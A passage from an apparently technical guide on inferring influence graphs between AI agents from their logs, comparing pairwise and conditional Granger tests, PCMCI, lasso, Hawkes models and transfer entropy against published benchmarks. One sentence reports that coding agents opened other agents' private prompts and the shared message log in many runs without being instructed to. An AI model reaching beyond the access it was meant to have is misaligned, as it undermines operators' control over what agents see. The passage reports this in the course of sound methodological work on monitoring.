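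Conditioning can also make a real edge harder to detect. *Detecting and quantifying causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, Nowack and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with 468 months of climate data. Warm surface water in the tropical Pacific is known to affect air temperatures over British Columbia about two months later. A test using the past of both series found this link, with a partial correlation of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.037. The researchers then added an artificial series that responded to the Pacific temperatures but affected nothing. Its past contained some of the same information, so conditioning on it lowered the partial correlation to 0.09. The link stayed significant in only 53% of the simulated versions of that series, compared with 85% when the added series was unrelated to the Pacific. Adding six more irrelevant series lowered the 53% to 40%.

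These drops look dramatic because the link was close to the 5% threshold from the start. But the same problem could easily arise in a team of agents. If one agent mostly repeats the planner's instructions, including that agent in the test will hide part of the planner's influence on the other agents.

### Three ways to condition on fewer series

Most agents probably respond to only a few others, so a test rarely needs all 61 coefficients. Three methods are commonly used to find the ones it does need.

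The first is sparse regression with the lasso. For each target, the operator fits one regression on the past of all the agents, choosing the coefficients that minimize

Σ (error)² + λ Σ |coefficient|.

The second term penalizes every coefficient in proportion to its size. If the predictors are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.10, a coefficient of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and one of 0.06 becomes zero. The operator draws an edge from each agent with at least one non-zero coefficient. A larger λ gives a sparser graph, and analysts often choose the λ that predicts best on held-out data. This gives good predictions but no stated error rate for the edges, so Uematsu and Yamagata added a correction and a test.

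The second method, greedy selection by conditional transfer entropy, is the step-by-step search that Novelli and colleagues run for each target. It adds the most informative remaining source at each step, then removes any sources that have become redundant.

The removal step matters because the best first choice can be wrong. Suppose that A and B both influence Y after two steps, and that a reporting agent P posts a noisy total of their activity after one step. P has no influence on Y. If all weights and noise variances are one and A and B have no memory, the selection goes like this:

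| Step | Sources of Y | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 3.00 |
| Add P | P | 1.67 |
| Add A | P, A | 1.50 |
| Add B | P, A, B | 1.00 |
| Remove P | A, B | 1.00 |

P comes first because its total contains information about both real sources, while A or B alone would lower the variance only to 2. Once A and B are both in the model, P adds nothing and can be pruned. Novelli and colleagues cite a proof that the method needs this pruning to converge to the right graph.

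The third method, PCMCI, works in the opposite direction, starting with every candidate and eliminating most of them. Its name combines the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, with "momentary conditional independence". *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a survey of causal discovery from time series, describes it as the most prominent method of this kind. It has four steps:

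1. For each target, list every lagged value of every series as a candidate. For 20 agents and three lags, this gives 60.
2. Drop the candidates that have no significant correlation with the target.
3. Test each remaining candidate again while conditioning on the strongest other candidate, then on the two strongest, and so on. Drop any that stop being significant.
4. Test every possible lagged edge from X to Y, conditioning on the candidates that survived for Y and on those that survived for X.

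The thresholds in steps 2 and 3 are deliberately lenient, typically between 0.1 and 0.4, because a missing condition can produce a false edge, while an unnecessary one only slightly reduces power. Conditioning on X's own sources in step 4 keeps autocorrelation from producing too many false positives. If three candidates remain for the coder and two for the planner, the final test needs only seven coefficients, as many as the pairwise test with three lags. In the climate example, PCMCI detected the real link more than 80% of the time even with all seven artificial series included.

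### When the graph converges to the true one

As the log grows without limit, the graphs from greedy selection and PCMCI converge to the true graph if the log includes every relevant series, the relations stay the same over time, and the time steps are short enough to separate causes from effects. The test must also be able to detect the kind of relation involved, and effects must not cancel exactly.

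The last condition is weaker than it was for pairwise tests. In the earlier example where agent 1's direct and indirect effects on agent 3 cancelled, a conditional test finds the direct edge because it holds agent 2's past fixed. Greedy selection and PCMCI still miss the two evenly balanced reviewers whose disagreement triggers a referee. Greedy selection never chooses either reviewer, and PCMCI drops both in its second step and then tests each without the other.

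Slow sampling can make the graph completely wrong. Suppose again that A influences B and B influences C, each after one step, and that A has no memory. If the log contains only every second step, A's recorded value still helps predict C two steps later. But the log misses the values of A that affect the recorded values of B, and the values of B that affect the recorded values of C. Even with unlimited data and all three agents in the log, a conditional test will miss both true edges and find only a false one, from A to C.

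A log may contain clues about effects that happen within a single recorded step. According to *Composable Causality* (Ferdous and Gani, 2026), data from a linear system with Gaussian noise can reveal which lagged edges exist, as long as no common cause is missing and no effects cancel out. The same data may leave the direction of some same-step edges undetermined. If the noise is non-Gaussian, those directions can be determined too, but this requires a different method from a Granger test.

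A missing common cause is the most serious problem. If the data omit the bug reports, a conditional test produces the same false edge from tester to reviewer as a pairwise test.

Conditioning can also create a false edge. Suppose the tester responds both to the planner's instructions and to the unlogged bug reports, and the reviewer responds only to the bug reports, one step later than the tester. On its own, the planner's past does not help predict the reviewer, so a pairwise test finds no edge between them. A conditional test also includes the tester's past. If the tester was busy when the planner had asked for little, there were probably many bug reports, and the reviewer is about to be busy too. With unit weights and variances, adding the planner's past lowers the variance of the prediction error for the reviewer from 1.67 to 1.50, so the conditional test finds a false edge from planner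 to reviewer.

Runge and colleagues therefore trust a missing edge more than a reported one. An unrecorded cause can easily explain why two series are related, but it is less likely to hide a direct influence. A test with low power, however, will often miss a direct influence.

Gaps in the log matter less if different agents are missing from different runs. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, simulated circuits of 12 neurons and pooled the covariances of the pairs recorded together in each session. The error in the estimated connections was 0.094 when every session recorded all the neurons and 0.307 when each recorded a third of them, compared with about 0.54 for guessing. Pooling helps only if every pair is recorded together in some sessions, so it would not help with a cause that no run records.

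### Recovery when every series is recorded

Novelli and colleagues tested greedy selection on random networks of 10 to 100 nodes, with an average of three sources per node. Half of the simulations used linear relations with Gaussian noise, and half used a chaotic nonlinear rule. The delays ranged from one to five steps, and the series were 100 to 10,000 steps long.

With 10,000 steps, average precision, recall and specificity were all above 98%, whatever the size of the network. Specificity is the share of absent edges that the method correctly leaves out, so in a sparse network it can be high even when the recovered graph is poor. A network of 100 nodes with 300 true edges has 9,600 absent ones, so a specificity of 98% would allow 192 false edges. The precision of 98% is more impressive because it means only about six false edges.

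Shorter series mainly reduced recall, especially in large networks, while precision stayed high. The researchers used a strict significance level of 0.001 for each target. Raising it to 0.05 identified more true edges at 1,000 steps without reducing precision, but at 100 steps it also added more false ones. An operator with a short log can therefore expect this method to miss many edges, but most of the edges it reports should be correct if the log includes every common cause.

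Novelli and Lizier then compared greedy selection with pairwise transfer entropy, in the linear form equivalent to a Granger test, on several kinds of network. They began with a ring of 100 nodes, each influenced by its four nearest neighbours, and gradually replaced these links with random ones. They also used 200-node networks with a few highly connected hubs, and a map of 71 macaque brain regions with 746 connections.

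| Network | Steps | Pairwise tests | Greedy conditional selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1,000 | Higher recall than the conditional method | High precision, lower recall |
| Ring | 10,000 | Nearly all true edges, but many false ones | Nearly perfect |
| More than 20% random links | 1,000 | Lower recall than the conditional method | High precision, higher recall |
| Mostly random links | 10,000 | Nearly all true edges, fewer false ones than on the ring | Nearly perfect |
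| Hubs, 200 nodes | 1,000 | Slightly higher recall than the conditional method | High precision |
| Hubs, 200 nodes | 10,000 | All or nearly all true edges, much lower precision than at 1,000 steps | Nearly perfect |
| Macaque brain, weak links | 1,000 | About as good as the conditional method | About as good as pairwise tests |
| Macaque brain, strong links | 10,000 | High recall, much lower precision | High recall and precision |

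Pairwise tests have higher recall on short series when a target's sources are related. Suppose A and B both influence Y, with unit weights, unit variances and no memory. The table shows the strength of the edge from A to Y as a log ratio.

| Correlation between A and B | Pairwise test | Conditional on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

When A and B are correlated, the pairwise test attributes part of B's effect to A, which makes the edge easier to detect. The conditional test removes that part. When A and B are unrelated, conditioning on B removes variation that would obscure A's effect. Neighbours on a ring share many sources and so tend to be correlated, which is why pairwise tests did better on rings and worse on random networks.

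The same overlap makes pairwise precision fall as the log grows. Indirect paths and common causes often leave only a faint predictive relation, which is indistinguishable from noise in a short log. For example, a false edge might have a log ratio of 0.002 and a true one 0.03. In a network of 100 nodes, Novelli and Lizier's threshold for pairwise tests was a p-value of 0.0001, which requires a likelihood-ratio statistic of about 15. With 1,000 steps, the statistic is typically about 2 for the false edge and 30 for the true one, so only the true edge passes. With 10,000 steps, the values are about 20 and 300, so both pass.

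Pairwise tests therefore work best at a particular series length, but Novelli and Lizier know of no way to find it in advance. A stricter threshold helps only partly, because in their comparisons the pairwise method still had lower precision than the conditional one when both found the same share of true edges. They recommend the pairwise method only when there is too little data for the conditional one.

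Conditional selection also multiplies computing time by roughly the number of sources per target. With 10,000 steps and up to 200 nodes, it took less than two hours per target on a single processor core. For most teams of agents, the amount of data is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

### How false edges distort the network

An operator may care more about the network's overall shape than about single edges, for example to find out which agent coordinates the others. A few false edges can badly distort the inferred shape.

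In Novelli and Lizier's simulations, pairwise tests did worst on networks with hubs. They gave ordinary nodes so many false incoming edges that some appeared to have more than ten times as many as they really had, and the real hubs no longer stood out. The hubs also lost *betweenness centrality*, the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. Some became indistinguishable from nodes at the edge of the network. For example, if a coordinator exchanges messages with ten agents who never contact one another, all 90 paths between those agents go through the coordinator. If the tests then add false edges between every pair of agents, the shortest paths between them bypass the coordinator.

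False edges also act as shortcuts, so pairwise graphs underestimated the average distance between nodes. They overestimated clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be linked to each other, because two nodes with a common source often appear linked. Short distances and high clustering together define a *small-world* network, so a pairwise graph can make an ordinary network look like one. The conditional method estimated all these properties accurately with 10,000 steps.

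Pairwise transfer entropy recovered the division into groups more reliably. Novelli and Lizier simulated five groups of 20 nodes and gradually moved links from within the groups to between them. Both transfer entropy methods accurately measured how separate the groups were, even though the pairwise one added many false edges. An operator could therefore trust a pairwise graph more when it shows two separate sub-teams than when it shows a leader.

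### Short logs and many series

Runge and colleagues' simulations are closer to the logs an operator is likely to have. They used only 150 steps, up to 100 series and five lags, with as many true links as series, all of the same strength.

Conditioning on all the other series detected about 80% of the true links with five series but only 40% with 20. It was impossible with more than 30 series, because there were more coefficients than time steps. PCMCI detected more links on average than full conditioning at every network size, and it still worked when the number of lagged values exceeded the number of time steps. Its average power was similar to or better than the lasso's, and the lasso's power varied more from link to link. In networks of ten series, the lasso consistently missed some links, while PCMCI detected 99% of the links more than 70% of the time.

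Full conditioning and PCMCI kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%, and the lasso's rate was lower. But with 20 series and five lags, only 20 of the 1,900 possible lagged links were true, so a 5% rate would add about 94 false ones. PCMCI's p-values therefore still need a correction such as Benjamini–Hochberg, as Runge and colleagues suggest.

The researchers also tested the methods on data that broke some of the assumptions. Measurement noise of up to a quarter of the system's own noise had little effect. When measurement noise was about equal to the system's own noise, PCMCI and the lasso produced too many false positives, because conditioning on a noisy record of a common cause removes only part of its effect. Adding a slow wave to the data hurt the lasso badly but not PCMCI. PCMCI did poorly on systems with no randomness at all, because a series' own past then contains most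 of the information another series could add.

Few real systems have a known graph. One is the circulation of air over the tropical Pacific, which detailed physical simulations have confirmed. In *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences*, Runge, Bathiany and colleagues (2019) applied pairwise Granger tests and PCMCI, which conditions on the other series, to monthly records from three regions. The pairwise tests linked every region to every other in both directions, while PCMCI came closer to the known circulation. With only three regions, this is more an illustration than a measurement of accuracy.

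### Simulated brain scans, where sampling is slow

Functional MRI scans measure blood flow, which follows brain activity with a delay that varies between regions. In the simulations in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019), one region affected another after about 50 milliseconds, but the scanner took a reading only every 1.2 seconds, so an effect could pass through many regions between two readings.

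Researchers simulated 18 small networks with feedback loops and gave each method 5,000 readings. Conditional Granger tests found most of the links but often got the direction wrong, classifying many one-way links as two-way, even though the researchers had tuned the significance threshold to 0.00001 on similar simulated data. Two new methods, which use the skewed or otherwise non-Gaussian shape of the signals instead of their order in time, had both precision and recall above 80% for directions. An earlier, larger simulation study by Smith and colleagues had found no method useful for determining direction.

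In *Whole-brain causal discovery using fMRI*, Arab, Ghassami and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on the same kind of simulated data. They scored each graph by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. PCMCI had the best median score on small networks of five to ten nodes. On a sparse network of 28 nodes, PCMCI and conditional Granger tests did about equally well, and both beat the two other methods that could handle a network of that size.

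Conditional Granger tests failed on the full macaque network, which has 91 regions and 1,615 connections. Their best F1 score, 0.33, came from a threshold so loose that the graph contained all 8,190 possible edges. This graph, which could be drawn without any data, has a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%.

Arab and colleagues did better with a modified version of PCMCI that skips the selection stage and conditions on the past of every region. This is surprising because Runge and colleagues found that selecting a few conditions improved power. Conditioning on every region even beat conditioning on each region's true sources, probably because the most important causes act between readings. A test can't condition on those causes directly, but the past of all the other regions gives some indication of them. An operator whose log has coarse time steps may therefore be better off conditioning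 on more series than PCMCI would select, if the log is long enough.

The modified method also adds links between regions whose signals are correlated within the same reading. When earlier readings don't show a link's direction, the method assumes that the link runs both ways, because two-way connections are common in primate brains. In the simulated network, only 214 of the 1,401 linked pairs were connected both ways, so the rule probably finds more of the links but also adds many false directions. Nobody has comparable knowledge about teams of AI agents to justify such a rule.

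### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks focus on cases where a method's assumptions fail. *TimeGraph* (2025) tests four methods on ten simulated data sets, each with four recorded series and 500 steps. It warns that PCMCI+, an extension of PCMCI that also tests for same-step links, can still produce false edges when common causes are hidden or relations are strongly nonlinear.

In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 11 methods and more than 110,000 runs. The methods included conditional Granger tests, a lasso version and PCMCI. The networks had 10 or 15 nodes, with series of 500 or 1,000 steps. The researchers broke one assumption at a time in eight ways, such as adding measurement noise, deleting values or giving pairs of series a hidden common cause. No method was best in every scenario, but methods based on neural networks, several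 of which extend Granger's idea to nonlinear relations, did best in most. None of the 11 methods was designed to handle hidden common causes.

In some of the simulated systems used for such comparisons, series further along a chain of influence have larger variances, so a method can score well by recovering the order from the variances alone. Ferdous and Gani measured this effect in their own benchmark and removed it by giving every series the same variance. Yi and colleagues found that one method, NTS-NOTEARS, instead did poorly on raw data and well after this adjustment. An operator who compares agents' message counts with their lines of code should check whether rescaling the series changes the graph.

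Scores from these benchmarks are also likely to be higher than an operator could achieve. Yi and colleagues report each method at the settings that gave its best score. Ferdous and Gani tested eight methods on nine graphs of four to eight series, each under nine conditions. They tuned the methods on one simulated run and scored them on ten others. This is fairer, but the tuning still used the true graph, which they acknowledge makes the results optimistic. An operator with a log of real agents has no true graph, and has to choose the threshold, the number of lags and the penalty without knowing which values give the most accurate edges.

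## Turning agent logs into series that can be tested

A log of AI agents is usually a list of events, each with a time, an agent and an action, such as sending a message, reading or writing a file, or calling another tool. Many logs also keep the text of messages and count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A Granger test requires one number per agent for every time step, so the operator must decide what to measure and how to divide up time. A bad choice can create false edges or hide real ones.

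### Exposure graphs that come with the log

Most logs already contain much of the exposure graph. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of up to 16 coding agents, all using the same Claude model, wrote small Python programs. They drew each run as a network whose nodes are agents and files. A message is an edge from sender to recipient, a write is an edge from agent to file, and a read is an edge from file to agent, each with a timestamp. If the planner writes a file at 10:02, the file exposes the coder to the planner if the coder reads it at 10:05, but not if the coder read it only at 10:01.

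*DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) records more about each delivery. Its Dynamic Interaction Graph has one point for each activation, a period in which an agent is working, and one for each event, such as a message or a partial result. Edges run from an activation to the events it generates, and from an event to the activation it triggers. Replacing each activation-event-activation path with a single edge between two agents gives an exposure graph. The edge labels show whether the receiving agent used, postponed, passed on or discarded the event. The result, which Yang and colleagues call a causal network, shows what triggered each activation. It is not an influence graph, because the agent might have produced the same output without the triggering event.

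An agent can't directly influence another agent that has no access to anything it produces or changes, so the operator can skip those pairs. In the earlier team of fifty with 100 real edges, suppose that each agent can receive output from only five others. That leaves 250 possible edges instead of 2,450. If all 100 real edges are among them and each has 80% power at the 5% threshold, the results change as follows:

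| | All 2,450 pairs | 250 possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| False edges with no correction | 118 | 8 |
| Real edges found by Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% target | 26 | 62 |
| Real edges found by Bonferroni | 7 | 18 |

The restriction also removes some false edges that no correction for multiple tests can remove. In the software team, the exposure graph contains only three of the 12 possible edges. It excludes the false edge from tester to reviewer, so the operator would never test that edge. Precision rises from 50% to 100%, and recall stays at 50%.

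The restriction removes more tests in some tasks than in others. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, each agent owned consecutive steps of a processing chain. In teams of eight, the average agent exchanged repeated messages with about three others, so about 12 of the 28 pairs remain, which require 24 directed tests instead of 56. In their other task, each agent held part of a shared specification and had 5.5 such partners on average, which leaves 44 tests. These counts are too low for an exposure graph because they leave out exposure through files and pairs with only a single message in either direction. They also leave out broadcasts, each of which exposes the whole team. Teams of 16 sent few messages to named agents but averaged 34 broadcasts per run.

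The operator should take the possible edges between agents from routing rules and file permissions, or from earlier runs. Picking the pairs that exchanged the most messages in the log under test can bias the results, because it favours agents that happened to be busy at the same time.

Permissions can also be misleading. Destefanis and Aste found that agents opened another agent's private prompt in 129 runs and the shared message log in 52, though no prompt contained an instruction to do so. An exposure graph based on the intended design would have missed these paths. The recorded network also has gaps, because file operations that agents perform through the command line are not recorded as edges. In ten runs, the network omitted the write that created the finished program for this reason.

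Influence through the outside environment is harder to record. One agent may change a database that another queries, use up a shared quota, or break a test server the team depends on. If the log has no entry linking the two agents, restricting the tests to recorded exposures will rule out a real influence. The operator can reduce this risk by treating databases and servers as points in the network, as Destefanis and Aste do with files.

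### What to measure

Activity counts are the easiest series to make. They measure how much an agent did but miss changes in what it did, which is why the counts in the first example missed the coder's influence on the reviewer. Token counts can be less precise than they look. The system that Destefanis and Aste used reports tokens per turn, so they divide each turn's output tokens equally among its tool calls. Two file operations in the same turn then get identical values, and a test on those values would pick up the effect of this division rule.

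A stance score expresses each message's position on one question as a number. If the agents are debating whether to release a program, a language model could rate each message from −1 (against) to 1 (for). The model must rate each message with no other messages in its input. Otherwise, an earlier message from the planner can change the coder's score even when that message had no effect on the coder.

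An agent also has no score at a step when it says nothing, which leaves gaps in its series. Carrying the last score forward fills the gaps with copies. In a run with 71 messages from eight agents and one step per message, each series would have 71 values, but only about nine would be real measurements. The copies add strong autocorrelation, which raises the standard test's false-positive rate.

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so similar passages get similar lists. It captures much more than a stance score does, but even a small embedding has several hundred numbers. With 384 numbers per message and one lag, predicting a single component of the coder's embedding takes 769 coefficients. The operator can reduce each embedding to a few numbers, but the test will then miss any influence on the discarded parts.

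*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) describes earlier studies that reduced text to simpler features. Ver Steeg and Galstyan measured transfer entropy between the topics of Twitter users' posts, and Kiddle and colleagues used toxicity scores to map how users affected one another's toxic language. An edge in a graph built this way applies only to the measured feature. An operator who tries counts, stance scores and several embedding components runs several tests per pair of agents and has to correct for all of them.

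### What clock to use

A step can be a fixed period of wall-clock time, a single event, a turn, or a round in which every agent acts once. Yang and colleagues use a logical clock that advances whenever an agent becomes active or an event arrives. This preserves the order of interactions, but one step may last a second and another several minutes.

A fixed speaking order can make every agent appear to predict the next. Suppose the planner, coder, tester and reviewer always speak in that order, and each series is 1 when its agent speaks and 0 otherwise. A pairwise test with one lag works out like this:

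- The coder's own last value leaves an error variance of 0.167 when predicting whether the coder speaks next.
- Adding the planner's last value reduces the error to zero, because the coder always speaks after the planner.
- Adding the tester's or reviewer's last value reduces it to 0.125, because neither of them ever speaks just before the coder.

The same holds for every target, so all 12 possible edges pass the test, even if no agent reads anything. But with four lags, each agent's own past predicts its turns perfectly, so the test can't find any edges. Neither the full graph nor the empty one shows whether any agent influences another.

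Measuring content instead of turns doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the discussion drifts slowly from one subject to another, and each message is a noisy reading of the current subject. When the coder speaks, the planner's last message is one step old and the coder's own is four steps old, so the planner's is a fresher reading. If the subject has an autocorrelation of 0.9 per step and the noise is as large as the variation in the subject, adding the planner's last message reduces the error in predicting the coder by 14%. Adding the coder's last message, which is three steps old when the planner speaks, reduces the error in predicting the planner by 7%. The strongest edges therefore form a ring that follows the speaking order.

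Using one row per round causes a different error. The coder answers the planner within the same row, so the planner's influence looks simultaneous. The planner answers the coder in the next row, so the coder's influence has a lag. The test can therefore find the edge from coder to planner and miss the one from planner to coder. The best remedy is to randomise the speaking order in each round. If the order is fixed, the operator can at least use the messages that each agent had received before it spoke.

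When series are indexed by wall time, a fixed schedule can look like influence. If one agent wakes every four hours and another always wakes ten minutes later, the first will appear to predict the second unless the test includes enough of the second agent's past to capture its schedule. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, looked for a four-hour cycle in the first week of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that reportedly woke about every four hours. Activity was spread almost evenly over the cycle, scoring 0.03 on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (all at a single point). This is evidence against one shared rhythm, but each agent could still have followed its own schedule.

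*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) warns that prompting simulated agents at synchronised intervals may inflate the activity of the whole network. An operator should therefore record when the system activated each agent, even if the agent then did nothing. Otherwise a zero in the series could mean that the agent chose to stay silent or that it had no chance to act.

### Bin width and varying delays

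To use wall time, the operator divides the log into bins and counts the events in each. Suppose the coder responds exactly ten seconds after each instruction, and instructions arrive at random times. With one-minute bins, the response falls in the same bin as the instruction five times out of six. Most of the influence then appears as a correlation within a single bin, which the Granger test doesn't use. With five-second bins, every response comes two bins after its instruction, so a test with two lags can detect the influence.

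Narrow bins also have drawbacks. If some responses take three minutes, five-second bins require 36 lags, so the pairwise regression has 73 coefficients. A half-hour run has only 360 such bins, and most will be empty. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons* (Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues, 2025) lists studies of cultured neurons that used bins from 0.04 to 750 milliseconds. Transfer entropy turned out to be very sensitive to bin width.

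Agents' delays also vary a lot. A coder may answer one instruction at once and the next only after finishing a long edit. The ordinary test handles mixed delays by spreading the effect over several coefficients, but this makes the relation less clear and requires more data. In *Variable-lag Granger Causality for Time Series Analysis*, Amornbunchornvej, Zheleva and Berger-Wolf (2019) use dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses one series to match a second as closely as possible. They then test whether the aligned series improves the prediction. They also require that the second series mostly trails the first and that a separate test finds them dependent.

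The researchers tried this on simulated pairs of 200 steps. In the related pairs, one series copied the other after a delay of up to 20 steps but stayed constant between steps 110 and 150. The ordinary test found the relation every time, while the new method found it 97% of the time when the series were autocorrelated. On unrelated autocorrelated series, the new method falsely reported a relation 5% of the time, compared with 22% for the ordinary test. The comparison may make the new method look better than it is, because the researchers allowed up to 80 lags, and a regression that used all of them would have more coefficients than usable observations.

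The method had a clearer advantage on schools of about 70 fish, in which 10 trained fish led the rest to food. It found the right direction of influence in 14 to 18 of 24 events, depending on the maximum lag, while the ordinary test found it in 2 to 5.

Time warping suits agents that imitate one another, but it is less suitable if the coder responds to more instructions by writing less. The alignment also makes even unrelated series look alike, which ordinary p-values don't account for. An operator could instead repeat the whole procedure, including the alignment, on series from different runs.

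Agent logs often allow a simpler solution. The Dynamic Interaction Graph stores both when the sender produced each event and when it arrived. If the log also shows when the coder opened each message, the operator can enter the planner's instruction in the series at that time. The measured delay then excludes the time before the coder saw the instruction, which may account for most of the variation in delay.

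### Hawkes processes

Another approach is to model the event times directly, without bins. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. Eichler, Dahlhaus and Dueck (2016), in *Graphical Modeling for Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Nonparametric Link Functions*, write the rate of agent i's events at time t as

λᵢ(t) = νᵢ + Σⱼ Σₛ φᵢⱼ(t − s),

where νᵢ is the agent's baseline rate, the sums run over every agent j and every time s at which j acted before t, and φᵢⱼ is a function called a kernel. The kernel describes how much an event by j raises i's rate, and for how long.

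Suppose the coder acts 0.5 times per minute on its own, and each instruction from the planner adds 0.6e⁻²ᵘ to that rate after u minutes. If the planner sent instructions half a minute and one minute ago, the coder's rate is now 0.5 + 0.6 × (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or about 0.80 per minute. The area under the kernel is 0.3, so each instruction directly triggers 0.3 actions on average. *Uncovering Causality from Multivariate Hawkes Integrated Cumulants* (2016) uses these areas as measures of direct influence.

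Eichler and colleagues proved that the kernel from j to i is zero everywhere exactly when j's past doesn't help predict i, given the past of every other series in the model, so testing whether the kernel is zero is a conditional test rather than a pairwise one. They also showed that event counts in very narrow bins approximately follow a vector autoregression, which makes a Hawkes model close to a conditional Granger test on finely binned counts. Like that test, it can give wrong results when a common cause is missing from the log.

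The standard model also assumes that average rates don't change over time, that no two events happen at the same moment, and that events never lower another agent's rate. A team of agents can easily violate all three assumptions. A scheduler may start several agents at once, or a reviewer's objection may make the coder stop. Many models also use a kernel that peaks immediately after an event, but an agent may need a minute to reply. *Hawkes Processes with Delayed Granger Causality* (2023) extends the model to effects that begin after a delay.

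Estimating the shape of the kernels takes a lot of data. *Second order statistics characterization of Hawkes processes and non-parametric estimation* (2014) simulated three processes that influenced one another in a circle and recovered both the directions of influence and the kernel shapes from about 100,000 events per process. Assuming a simple shape requires far fewer events but gives wrong answers if the assumption is wrong.

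Some recent simulations of AI agents use Hawkes processes to generate the timing of agents' actions rather than to infer influence. In *HawkesLLM* (2026), a fitted Hawkes model determines which agent acts next and when, and a language model then writes the text. A test on the event times from such a simulation would recover the settings of the timing model, regardless of what the agents wrote.

### Transfer entropy from event times

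Shorten and colleagues measure transfer entropy in continuous time. For a source X and a target Y, the transfer entropy per unit of time is

(1/τ) × Σ ln[rate of Y given both pasts / rate of Y given its own past],

where τ is the length of the recording and the sum runs over Y's events. If the coder acts at a moment when its expected rate is 0.80 per minute given both pasts, but 0.65 given its own past alone, that action contributes ln(0.80 / 0.65), or 0.21 nats. The periods between events need no separate terms.

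The estimator describes each agent's past by the intervals between recent events. A single interval can record a long silence precisely, whereas bins would need a long row of zeros. The estimator calculates the rates from earlier moments with similar intervals, so it doesn't assume a particular kernel. Shorten and colleagues combine it with the greedy selection that Novelli and colleagues used.

The method was tested on simulated networks of 50 neurons. Each neuron had three sources that made it more likely to fire and two that made it less likely, so 250 of the 2,450 possible edges were real. Precision stayed above 90% except when the method found very few edges. Recall was low with 100 events per target but rose quickly with more events. With 3,000 events, the method recovered the networks almost perfectly when the neurons' activity was only weakly synchronised.

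Stronger synchrony made the inhibiting sources harder to find. When the whole network fires together, an inhibiting neuron fires at about the same time as its target, which hides its effect until the method accounts for the sources that excite the target. The same could happen in a team of agents. If a new task makes all the agents busy, a reviewer whose objections slow the coder down may be most active when the coder is, which would hide the slowing effect.

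Pairwise tests with the same estimator did much worse than the conditional method. In the weakly synchronised networks, the conditional method found more than 90% of the true edges with very few false ones, while the pairwise tests produced many more false edges when they found as many true edges. In the strongly synchronised networks, the pairwise tests found about 60% of the true edges before false ones began to dominate. The article gives the number of events per target in this comparison as 500 in one place and 1,000 in others.

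Few agent runs produce nearly this many events. The table uses the average number of messages in two of Destefanis and Aste's experiments and the number of model calls in a 20-agent run by Yang and colleagues.

| Team | Events per run | Events per agent | Runs for 100 events per agent | Runs for 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 agents, shared specification | 71.3 messages | 8.9 | 12 | 337 |
| 16 agents, processing chain | 46.8 messages | 2.9 | 35 | 1,026 |
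| 20 agents, counting task | 92 calls | 4.6 | 22 | 653 |

Including file operations and other tool calls would raise the counts, but probably not enough for a reliable graph from one run. Data from large platforms don't necessarily help. Eziz's data contain 223,317 comments, but more than 25,000 agents had accounts, an average of under nine comments each. The data also record which comment each reply answers, so an analyst can map who replied to whom without any test.

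### Semantic transfer entropy

Goodall and colleagues avoid reducing each message to a number. Their semantic transfer entropy measures how much one speaker's text helps a language model predict another's. To measure it from planner to coder, the operator takes a message that the coder wrote and calculates its probability twice:

1. The language model reads the whole conversation up to that point.
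2. The model reads the same conversation, but while predicting the coder's message it can't use the planner's recent messages.

The measure is the log probability of a coder's message with the planner's text minus its log probability without that text, divided by the number of tokens in the message and averaged over the coder's messages. If a 20-token message has a log probability of −40 bits with the planner's text and −50 bits without it, the planner's text contributes 0.5 bits per token.

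The second calculation blocks the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, from the coder's message to the planner's messages. Deleting the planner's messages instead would change how the model represents everything that came after them. With attention blocked, the other agents' messages can still draw on the planner's text, and the coder's message can draw on theirs. The measure therefore reflects the planner's direct contribution given the rest of the conversation, like a conditional test. If another agent repeats the planner's instruction, the planner will get little credit for it.

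Goodall and colleagues tested the measure on three kinds of two-person conversation:

| Conversations | Comparison | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 synthetic dialogues | From flexible speakers; from rigid speakers | 0.52; 0.46 |
| 300 attempts to persuade someone to donate | From persuader to listener; the reverse | 1.70; 0.05 |
| 133 counselling sessions | From therapist to client in low-quality sessions; in high-quality sessions | 1.62; 0.76 |

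In the synthetic dialogues, the researchers told a language model how flexible each speaker should be and alternated who spoke first in the mixed pairs. Flexible speakers predicted their partners' text slightly better. The main results held with three different language models as the predictor.

These experiments show that the measure responds to speakers' styles and roles. None of them had a known influence graph, so they don't show how many edges the measure would get right in a team of agents. The large gap in the persuasion data may simply arise because persuaders ask questions, and a question makes its answer much easier to predict, whether or not the listener changes their mind.

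For short runs, the method has an important advantage over the others because a pretrained language model supplies the probabilities, so the operator doesn't have to estimate hundreds of coefficients from the log. Even if the coder sends only nine messages, each one gives a measurement. In a run with 71 messages and eight agents, scoring every message against every other agent takes at most 568 calculations, since each message needs one with full access and seven with one agent blocked. The operator could judge significance by substituting planner messages from other runs on the same task.

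The results still depend on what text the language model is given. If the coder's private instructions and the planner's messages both mention a deadline, a model that isn't given the instructions will attribute the coder's talk of deadlines to the planner. Goodall and colleagues state that interpreting the results as causal requires the same assumptions as it does for a Granger test, and that the language model must predict the text adequately.

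### Pooling runs of the same system

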